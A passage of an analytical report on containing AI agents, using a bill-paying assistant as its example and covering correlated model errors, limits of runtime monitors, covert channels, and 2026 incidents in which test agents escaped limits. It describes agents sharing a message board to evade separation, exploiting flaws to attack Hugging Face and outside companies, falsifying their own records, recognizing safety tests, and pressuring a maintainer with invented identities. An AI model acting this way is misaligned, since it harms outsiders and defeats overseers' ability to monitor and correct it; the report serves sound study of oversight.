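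Suspension still protects the company, because a suspended assistant cannot pay anyone. The governance graph can therefore be useful as a set of automatic limits even if it does not deter the assistant. For example, the assistant could lose the power to pay after two invoices do not match their purchase orders, and go back to preparing drafts. The company would have to suspend every copy with the same model and settings, because otherwise someone could start another copy with a clean record in seconds.

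Institutions also depend on unwritten understandings. A clerk told to clear the overdue invoices knows that deleting them doesn't count, and the law of implied authority relies on such understandings. Language models have learned much of this from human writing, but training can also produce a goal that only happens to coincide with the intended one. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

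Until the coin moved, the agents' behavior was consistent with either goal. Similarly, an assistant that had handled only honest invoices might have learned to pay any invoice that looks familiar. The company should therefore test the assistant during its probation with some forged invoices that look familiar and some genuine ones that look strange. It also needs to spell out prohibitions that would be too obvious to state to a human clerk.

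### Copies as second signatures

Separation of duties relies on independence, and two AI models may be less independent than two people. Suppose a forged letter fools a particular model 2% of the time, and the company requires approval from two models. The chance that the letter fools both is:

P(both) = p² + r · p(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of fooling one model, and r is the correlation between the models' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the models always fail together.

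| Correlation between errors (r) | Chance that the letter fools both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% |
| 1 | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two reviewers' failures makes a joint failure about six times as likely as if they were independent. Two copies of one model reading the same letter would probably have a much higher correlation, although some randomness in their answers would keep it below 1. The copies can make the same mistake without communicating, whereas Leeson had to order his staff at Barings to record false trades.

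Nadella recommends that no model verify its own work and that no important outcome depend on a single model. Using models from different developers should help, but they may have learned from much of the same text and make some of the same mistakes. The company can also give the two models different evidence. If the second model sees only the proposed account number and the supplier's existing records, a persuasive letter cannot influence it directly.

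Different models could still cooperate deliberately, and in 2026 agents that were supposed to work in isolation did act together. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents that seem safe alone may learn to collude through repeated contact, possibly by hiding signals in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions. Restricting what the second model receives also makes collusion harder, as long as the first model cannot choose the wording.

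Speed causes a different problem for institutions. Danzig points out that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries, while machine intelligence spreads and operates too fast to allow as much time for reflection. Leeson needed more than two years to ruin his bank, but an assistant could submit 200 payments during the bookkeeper's lunch break, so a monthly review that suits a clerk would come too late. The company could require a review after every 50 payments and have the bank hold new payments until the next day.

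### Overseers who cannot judge the work

The bookkeeper can tell whether a payment matches an invoice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance rest on a similar unstated assumption, that the people who supervise any authority have minds roughly comparable to those of the people who exercise it. Citizens can follow a judge's reasons, and legislators can assess a central bank, even if they need help from experts.

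Rost examines six requirements for authority, each through an existing institution in which one side knows much more than the other:

| Requirement | Institution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | A Wisconsin court allowed a secret scoring tool in 2016, but only as advice to judges and with written warnings |
| Accountability | Central banks | Published minutes, testimony and appointments check the bank separately, so one can be weak while the others work |
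| Ability to correct or remove | Roman dictators | A six-month limit and social pressure worked on Cincinnatus, who resigned after sixteen days, but later emergency powers often lasted |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | European Commission | Governments, parliament and courts can resist it, but critics find too little political contest |
| Decisions at the lowest workable level | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Enough objections force a review, but the Commission may keep its proposal |
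| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reformers added layers of supervision but left much of the old system in place |

None of these institutions is perfect, but each has overseers who can judge at least some of its work. Rost then imagines an AI that is far more capable than any human institution and holds limited public authority, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Even if the AI tries to do its job, four of the six requirements would go unmet for structural reasons. Better design might fix two of these failures by limiting the AI's scope and avoiding dependence on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, which concern public justification and freedom from arbitrary power, need new theory. Citizens, courts and legislators would also all have lost the ability to evaluate the AI, so checks that normally work separately would weaken together.

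One could object that the result follows from the definition, because an AI that nobody can understand will fail a test of whether people understand it. Rost replies that the same framework gave varied results for existing institutions. This shows that not everything fails the test, but the conclusion about superintelligence still depends heavily on the assumed gap in ability. The bill-paying assistant is far from superintelligent, but the argument would matter more if the company also asked it to assess a complex contract that nobody on the staff understood.

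Overseers have also long coped with work they could not judge. According to Caputo, US courts faced this problem after Congress created the first modern federal regulatory agency in 1887 to regulate railroads. The courts could not evaluate the agency's economics, so over time they turned to checking whether it had followed proper procedures and recorded its evidence. A century later, Justice John Paul Stevens said of a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Checking procedure preserved some accountability, but it came to take a great deal of time and work. Caputo's example is a recent change to one number in an air-quality standard, which took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. However, the agencies' experts were human, and other human experts could challenge them.

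*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six governance arrangements, five that already apply to AI and one from nuclear inspection that people propose as a model. Public justification and protection from arbitrary power were the most consistently strained. The ability to correct or stop a system depended more on institutional design, because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration "strong" on this ability because it can recall medical devices that use AI. The ratings are one analyst's judgments, and Rost acknowledges that the six cases cannot separate the effects of more capable AI from those of weaker institutions.

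This difference affects some containment measures more than others. A payment ceiling works equally well if the assistant is cleverer than everyone at the company, because the bank only has to count money and refuse a transfer. Probation and audits, however, need someone who can recognize bad work. Rost also cites research in which advanced models recognized safety tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behavior. If the assistant can tell when the bookkeeper is watching, a clean probation record is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterward.

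### Where software is easier to govern

Law mostly acts after the event, as when a company has to pay for a clerk's unauthorized order and then seek the money from the clerk. Ghoroghi distinguishes this kind of enforcement from "regimentation", which makes a violation impossible. Ghoroghi proposes regimentation for a building where AI agents run the heating. Software with a physical model of the building would sit between the agents and the controls and stop forbidden commands from reaching the boiler.

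Blocking a command does not guarantee the desired result. Ghoroghi notes that a room can still become too cold if the weather changes or the software's model is wrong. Refusing a command must also leave the heating in a safe state, and each permitted command may use capacity that a later one needs. A company that blocks payments has similar problems. A refused electricity bill remains unpaid, so someone has to deal with it before the supplier cuts off the power. Spending on stationery may use up a monthly limit before the rent is due. Ghoroghi presents the design as a research agenda and has not yet shown that it works in a building.

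Blocking also removes a clerk's freedom to break a rule for a good reason and explain afterward. If a burst pipe is flooding the office, a clerk might exceed a $500 limit to pay a plumber, and the company would probably be grateful. If software blocks the payment, the company needs someone who can approve it quickly.

Software can also keep a much fuller record than a clerk. Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave evidence that people can read and nobody can alter, so that a company can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's account. Caputo adds that an AI auditor could examine every case instead of a sample. Suppose an auditing program reads all 4,800 of the company's payments in a year and recognizes 90% of false ones. A single theft then has a 90% chance of being discovered, compared with at most 1.25% in the random sample of 60. If the program wrongly flags 0.4%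 of honest payments, the bookkeeper has about 19 false alarms to investigate, which is manageable.

The 90% figure is an assumption, and it would be too high if the auditor shared the assistant's errors. People may also accept the auditor's conclusions without thinking. Caputo suggests measuring how quickly officials approve an AI's recommendations and how often they reject them. Approvals that come faster than anyone could read the files would show that officials are not really reviewing them.

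The most ambitious claim is Caputo's argument that researchers can inspect a neural network in ways they cannot inspect a human brain. Psychologists have found that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgments, so an official's written reasons may differ from the real ones. With a neural network, researchers might one day confirm that the model considered a citizen's objection, or detect signs of deception. Courts could then examine how a decision was made instead of relying so much on paperwork.

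Caputo also thinks training may align an AI more directly than pay and discipline align an employee, though the CoinRun agents show how training can go wrong. He calls these possibilities speculative, and the limited progress of interpretability so far supports that description. He says his larger proposal, AI-assisted oversight of government, will work only if the effort of checking grows more slowly than the complexity of what officials check.

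### Which tools carry over

The tools that carry over best limit what a person can do and do not depend on why the person might do it. For the bill-paying assistant, the main institutional tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Does it carry over? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Signing limits and earmarked budgets | Yes, and software can make them stronger | Have the bank refuse payments outside them |
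| Need-to-know access | Yes | Keep payroll and other unneeded records out of reach |
| Probation | With changes | Count payments instead of months, include forged invoices and start again after a major update |
| Separation of duties | With changes | Use different models or a person, and give each different evidence |
| Audit | With changes | Check every payment against records the assistant cannot alter |
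| Complaints from outsiders | With changes | Send complaints directly to a person |
| Unwritten understandings | Only partly | Write down important limits and test unusual cases |
| Fear of dismissal, prosecution or disgrace | No | Remove the assistant's access after a failure, but do not count on the threat to prevent one |

The process for handling complaints needs to change for AI because a complaint may reach only the assistant that caused the problem. A supplier who has not received a payment will probably write to the address on the company's purchase orders. If the assistant reads that mailbox, it may answer the complaint itself, and nobody at the company will learn that anything went wrong.

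## What a boundary cannot enforce even in principle

A bank can refuse a payment over the ceiling however clever the assistant is. Some other rules are beyond any check of this kind, even one that has no bugs and sees everything the assistant does. Suppose the company writes three rules for its bill-paying assistant:

- never pay a supplier who is not on the approved list;
- eventually pay every valid bill;
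- reveal nothing about salaries to outsiders.

Software that can monitor and stop the assistant can enforce the rule about approved suppliers, but not the rules about valid bills and salaries. Computer scientists have proved this and several related limits since the 1970s. Each proof depends on assumptions, and a company can often avoid a limit by changing one of them, though the assistant usually does less useful work as a result.

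### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by following a program's steps as it runs and halting it before any step that would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. The monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or what it would have done with different input.

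A monitor can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation becomes final after a finite number of steps. If a run s breaks the rule, there must be some step i for which:

(first i steps of s) + (any continuation) = a run that breaks the rule

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if nothing that happens later can undo a violation of it. "Never pay an unlisted supplier" is one, because the assistant can't undo the fact that it made the payment. To enforce some safety properties, a monitor has to remember what happened earlier, but often not much of it. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, where the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. To enforce a monthly spending cap, the monitor has to keep a running total.

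A boundary cannot enforce a rule such as "eventually pay every valid bill." If an assistant has ignored a bill for 90 days, it could still pay on day 91, so no finite record proves that it has broken the rule. Halting the assistant would not help, since it would then pay nobody. Schneider describes a similar problem in electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the program deliver it.

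A deadline solves part of the problem. "Pay every valid bill within 30 days" is a safety property, because if the assistant breaks it, anyone can see that on day 31. Schneider points out that a monitor still cannot enforce a limit on elapsed time, because it cannot stop time from passing. The company could have software alert the bookkeeper on day 25, but then a person has to make the payment.

Some rules become enforceable if software can delay an action as well as allow or refuse it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends email and moves money, and the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A check that has to decide on each payment immediately cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot recall a payment it has allowed, and refusing one may block a payment that somebody was about to confirm. Software that holds the payment until the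 confirmation arrives can enforce it. This works for bank transfers, which can wait a day, but not for an action that has to happen at once.

Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor checks every action (complete mediation), that it can halt the program, and that the program cannot tamper with it. The theorem therefore gives an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and a real monitor will enforce less if the company has overlooked a route around it.

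### Secrets and pairs of runs

Suppose the company lets the assistant read the payroll total so that it can keep enough cash for payday. A supplier asks when to expect its money, and the assistant replies, "On the 28th." The reply doesn't mention salaries, but if the assistant would have said "the 20th" had the payroll been smaller, the date reveals something about them. Whether the reply breaks the secrecy rule therefore depends on what the assistant would have said if the payroll had been different.

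Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a name to rules of this kind. An ordinary rule divides individual runs into allowed and forbidden ones. A hyperproperty applies to a whole system, represented by the set of all its possible runs. In a simple form, secrecy about salaries requires that for any two possible runs t and t′:

same public inputs in t and t′ ⇒ same messages to outsiders in t and t′

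This has to hold even if the salaries differ between t and t′. A monitor that follows a single run cannot check this, because it has no second run to compare with the first.

Tightening the limits on a system can also break a hyperproperty, whereas it never breaks a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can choose to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options leaves a system that always outputs the secret. Similarly, a company that restricts the replies its assistant may send could make the remaining replies more revealing.

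*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Slots 10 and 11 are both free in each of two runs, but the assistant offers slot 10 when the user's busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. The paper proves that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leak of this kind. Each run by itself could have come from an assistant that keeps the secret, so flagging it would risk a false alarm.

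They also had nine language models judge such runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight models never blocked the leak. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in three trials, about as rarely as it blocked a harmless control. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in every trial, so leniency alone doesn't explain why they missed the leak. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight models flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

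A monitor that tracks earlier disclosures can still catch many leaks within a single run. In another test, an agent built on Qwen3-30B made individually permitted disclosures that together revealed more of a calendar than its user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose only reduced this to 20 runs, while one that tracked the total disclosed reduced it to zero and blocked no harmless runs.

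Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect leaks that show only when runs are compared. The company could accept false alarms, for example by blocking every message to a supplier after the assistant has read the payroll. It could test the assistant offline with different payroll figures and compare the replies. Or it could compare runs while the assistant is working, before a reply goes out. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, two replies can differ by chance, so any comparison gives only statistical evidence. A comparison can also measure the wrong thing. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 first seemed to find a leak because the researchers' software had counted a difference in wording, although the slots on offer were identical. After correcting this, the researchers found no leaks in 80 trials, which is still compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7%.

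The company could instead prevent the leak by using a separate session, which never receives the payroll, to write the replies. Information-flow labels can approximate this protection, though they also block some harmless messages. Either way, the assistant can no longer take payday into account when it answers a supplier, so it may promise payment on a day when the account will be nearly empty.

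### Whether a right can ever leak

Permissions change as people grant them and pass them on, so the company may want to know who could ever gain the right to pay, as well as who has it today. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general procedure can determine who could ever gain such a right.

The model is a table with a row for every user or program, a column for every object, and a list of rights in each cell. Rules change the table. One might let a file's owner give anyone the right to read it, and another might let a program create a new program. A right leaks if some sequence of these changes puts it into a cell that did not already contain it. To make the question useful, the company would first leave out anyone it trusts not to pass the right on, such as the manager. It could then ask whether the right to pay could reach an agent such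 as the marketing department's.

The proof builds permission systems that imitate computers. A Turing machine is a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a fixed list of instructions. Harrison and colleagues translate any such machine into permissions:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a user, who owns the user representing the next square. Ownership keeps the squares in order.
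2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that this user holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the user at the position the machine is reading.
3. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a rule that deletes the old symbol and state and enters new ones. If the machine runs past the last square, a rule creates another user.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state.

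Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine will finish. If such a procedure existed, a program could apply it to its own code and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicted. A general test for leaking rights would also determine whether any given machine finishes, so it cannot exist either.

The result applies to permission systems in general, and Harrison and colleagues say explicitly that people may still be able to prove a particular system safe. There are also restricted kinds of system for which a general test does exist:

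| Restriction | Can a procedure decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Each rule makes only one change to the table | Yes, but few realistic systems are this simple |
| No rule creates new users or objects | Yes, but it may take far too long |
| Rights spread only by the rules of the Take-Grant model | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

If each rule makes only one change, the shortest leaking sequence has a maximum length, so a program can try every sequence up to that length. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected a mistake in the original analysis of these systems. Without new users or objects, the table has a finite number of possible states, but the number can be enormous. Four users, ten objects and three kinds of right give 120 possible entries and 2¹²⁰ possible tables, or about 10³⁶. The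 textbook chapter *Foundational Results* dates the Take-Grant result to the same year as the general proof.

A company can avoid the general question by keeping its rules simple. If only the manager may grant the right to pay, and nobody who receives it may pass it on, anyone can see who could end up with it. A fixed limit on everything an agent delegates gives similar assurance without having to analyze each possible sequence of delegations.

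An agent's rules can also become too complicated to analyze. Ray shows that when rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no procedure can always tell whether a given set of rules will ever forbid anything. Such a procedure exists for a simpler class of rules that covers spending caps and revoked access, though it may be slow.

Researchers can also try to prove that a particular set of rules is safe, as *Tether* (2026) does for a 24-rule policy that restricts an agent's actions on a computer. A language model helps write the proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. The proof shows that seven safety conditions hold for every starting state and every finite sequence of actions the policy allows. But it relies on the policy's description of those actions, so an action with an undescribed side effect could still cause harm.

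### Signals through shared resources

Information can escape even if no program gains an access right it should not have. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson examined how a borrowed program might release data it is supposed to keep confined. If that program shares a computer with another, it may be able to signal by changing something both can observe, such as how busy the machine is. A list of permitted messages does not include this signal because the designers did not intend it as a way to communicate.

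At one bit a second, a signal carries 10.8 kilobytes a day, so a 5-gigabyte archive would take more than 1,200 years to leak, but a 16-character password would take about two minutes. Slowing such signals down therefore protects large collections of data much better than short secrets. Lampson's problem arises only if the sender can affect something that the receiver can observe. The company can run the assistant on a separate machine, which removes many shared resources, and keep passwords out of the assistant's reach. But it cannot remove every observable effect of an assistant whose job is to send emails and payments.

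### Programs that nobody can clear in advance

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no procedure can reliably determine in advance whether a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best human minds, will do harm. They define containment strictly, as a control procedure that stops the system whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. They also assume that the system can carry out any computation and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world.

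No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. A proof that first appeared in a 2016 preprint uses a program that runs a second program in isolation, then harms people if, and only if, the second program finishes. A perfect test for harm could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November. Watching the program could prove it harmful, if it opened the safe, but could never prove it harmless, because it might open the safe at the next number.

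With a time limit, the question can be answered, but not always quickly. If a program may run for at most an hour, a checker can run it in a sandbox for an hour and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. One such program runs the checker on its own code and, if the verdict arrives with time to spare, does the opposite. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, however, Pérez-Acle found that this difficulty was not typical and came from programs designed to cause it.

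Several replies accept the proof but not the conclusion that containment is hopeless. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says the argument does not rule out practical work on safety. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the impossibility concerns arbitrary systems. Engineers could instead build a system from parts with proven properties and force it to stop after a fixed number of steps. They could also add a filter that checks every output and replaces any forbidden one with a harmless default. The system would then never produce an output the filter forbids, although the defaults may make it less accurate. Melo and colleagues think the main difficulty is defining which outputs are acceptable.

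The filter avoids the problem because it only has to recognize a bad output, not predict whether the system will ever produce one. The bank's limit on payments works the same way.

A cautious monitor can also give up the other half of the strict definition, which requires it to allow everything harmless, and refuse anything it cannot establish to be safe. Pérez-Acle describes what such a monitor needs as a list it can check, which includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may admit or refuse any other program. For the bill-paying assistant, the monitor might have to allow payments to listed suppliers that match a purchase order. A legitimate invoice without a purchase order would have to wait for the bookkeeper.

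Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They grant that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. Their proof does not establish this claim about usefulness. The claim may be right for a machine meant to work on everything at once, but it is much less persuasive for an assistant that pays stationery bills.

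Caution can be expensive even in ordinary work. Ray had small language models judge each action of an agent in 949 test runs that included prompt-injection attacks:

| Check on the agent's actions | Actions blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter check prevented most successful attacks but blocked more than three-quarters of the agent's actions. The drop in attacks with the lighter check could have been chance. The agent was a small model that completed only about a quarter of its tasks without any check, so these figures are a poor guide to how stronger systems would perform. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, the stricter check prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only with it. An agent may respond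 to a refusal by trying something else, so a company cannot calculate a check's effect by removing the actions it would have blocked from old logs.

### What an action means

These proofs assume that a machine can recognize the forbidden act, such as a payment to an unlisted account or an operation called "harm humans". Real harm is often harder to identify. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier, "We have paid invoice 418. Please release the goods." This is useful information if the company has paid, but could be part of a fraud if it has not. The recipient, the wording and the permission to send the message are the same in both cases.

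A monitor needs more than the text of an instruction to tell whether an action is authorized. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of actions in which the action and the text of the instruction were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted material that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the action would have to guess, and would be right half the time. When the judges were also told where the instruction came from, the smallest model still did no better than guessing, a larger one identified the unauthorized action in 56.1% of pairs, and the largest did so in 96.7%. Knowing the origin can therefore help a great deal if the judge is able to use it, but a user can also give a false instruction, knowingly or not.

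The company's software can catch a false statement about the past by checking the bank's records before it lets the email about invoice 418 go out. A promise such as "We will pay you on Friday" is harder to check, because whether it is fraudulent depends on whether the company intends to pay, and on Wednesday the bank's records look the same either way. The company could require the assistant to schedule the payment before promising it, but somebody could still cancel the payment on Thursday.

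## What happened when contained agents reached open networks

A false promise of payment can harm a supplier who never agreed to deal with an opaque system, but agents did more serious harm to outsiders during 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents under test had acted against real organizations or people. These cases are the best evidence so far of how containment fails on open networks. They are a poor guide to how often an office assistant would do the same, because most come from cybersecurity tests in which agents were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards.

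### What an open network adds

When the company connects the bill-paying assistant to its bank account, it accepts a risk to its own money, which it can cap by setting a limit at the bank. That limit doesn't protect a stranger whose website the assistant damages, and who never agreed to any risk.

A permitted route can also lead further than its approvers expected, because some services will contact others on request. If the assistant is allowed to use one service, and that service can contact a second, the assistant may be able to affect the second even though its permissions don't cover it. On the internet, a few such links can let it reach almost any other service.

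Shared services can connect agents that an operator has confined separately. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way past their network limits. If they work in isolation, about one of them gets out. If they can all write to the same service and read from it, the first to find a way out can tell the others. The chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

On average, about 840 agents could then get out, although the limits on each agent are no weaker than before.

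People and other agents can also act on an agent's behalf. An assistant that cannot change a supplier's bank details could ask an employee who can, or another company's agent, to do it. Conditions also change after somebody grants permission. A harmless website may get a new owner, or an upgrade may make the assistant much better at finding routes that the previous version missed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

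In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the intended limits. Each agent had its own sandbox, most agents were not supposed to communicate with one another, and OpenAI turned off internet access for many tasks. But agents could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from the internet.

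That service undermined both the separation between agents and the network limit. Agents in many sandboxes shared it and had permission to leave files there, so they used it as a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents didn't need a software flaw to build the first board. Lampson had described signaling through shared resources in theory, and the board did this in practice with far more capacity. Agents did use flaws to reach the internet, including some previously unknown ones. OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent that had already gained control of the machine running its sandbox, but the agent later got out through the package service.

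Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 of the Hugging Face server processes that handle datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and saw a limited amount of internal data. They also misused an account at another service and took over an application belonging to a customer of a third service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

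| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | Advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | An outage caused by heavy agent activity, and signs that agents had taken administrator control of the service | Took the service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and added restrictions, then resumed testing on July 7 |
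| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The June 27 decision is striking because the responders already knew about the message board. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later did not know that the board existed or understand its importance. They erased it only as a side effect of rebuilding the service, and agents built another on July 8.

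Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, as one of the main findings, that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, a week before OpenAI realized the agents were its own.

### Why hundreds of agents joined

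OpenAI invited METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

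Many of these agents had been given tasks with no solution. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These 198 tasks were 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

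Messages from other agents also influenced what an agent was willing to do. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization, although the second had no authority to give it. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

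In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had falsified their own records. The cases were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scoring program rather than people. Even so, if an assistant can alter its own log, a company should not rely on that log to check the assistant's payments.

When OpenAI trained the model that drove the attack, the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication and probing of its systems had increased over a training run that contributed to the model. Training had also rewarded some of the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to probe again. In terms of the earlier bound on expected loss, a boundary failure that staff did not deal with in May may have raised the chance of another in July.

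METR's study is strong evidence about what the agents did during the week of the attack, but it leaves out much of the incident. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied on AI to read most of the material. They could not run the main model. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the planned fixes would work, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

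OpenAI has since removed the package service from these research environments and added controls so that one compromised service should not by itself give agents internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

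OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring. An alert is also useful only if staff act on it, and on June 27 they let the test continue.

### One evaluator and three other developers

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in test runs that this search had missed. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

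In one case, the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to an unrelated security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. When Anthropic contacted the victims in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

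Google confirmed similar cases in September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular, but stopped once it recognized that they were real. Meta had disclosed an incident of its own in August. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into the systems of an organization that Meta did not name. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular".

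The failures at the three developers therefore had a common source, much as two reviewers running on the same model can make the same mistake. Irregular told Sabin that it had fixed all known problems. A person familiar with the matter said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side may have expected the other to check the connection.

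### The UK test with internet access

AISI's agents had internet access because the testers wanted them to have it. AISI's *Incident Report* confirms that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It counted 19 separate actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
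|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a real maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

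The figure of nine runs in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Every agent stayed inside its sandbox, and AISI says that none tried to break out. The public internet connected them, just as the package service connected OpenAI's agents.

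In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI does not consider this a full explanation, because agents also took unauthorized actions when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because testers had previously thought this unnecessary.

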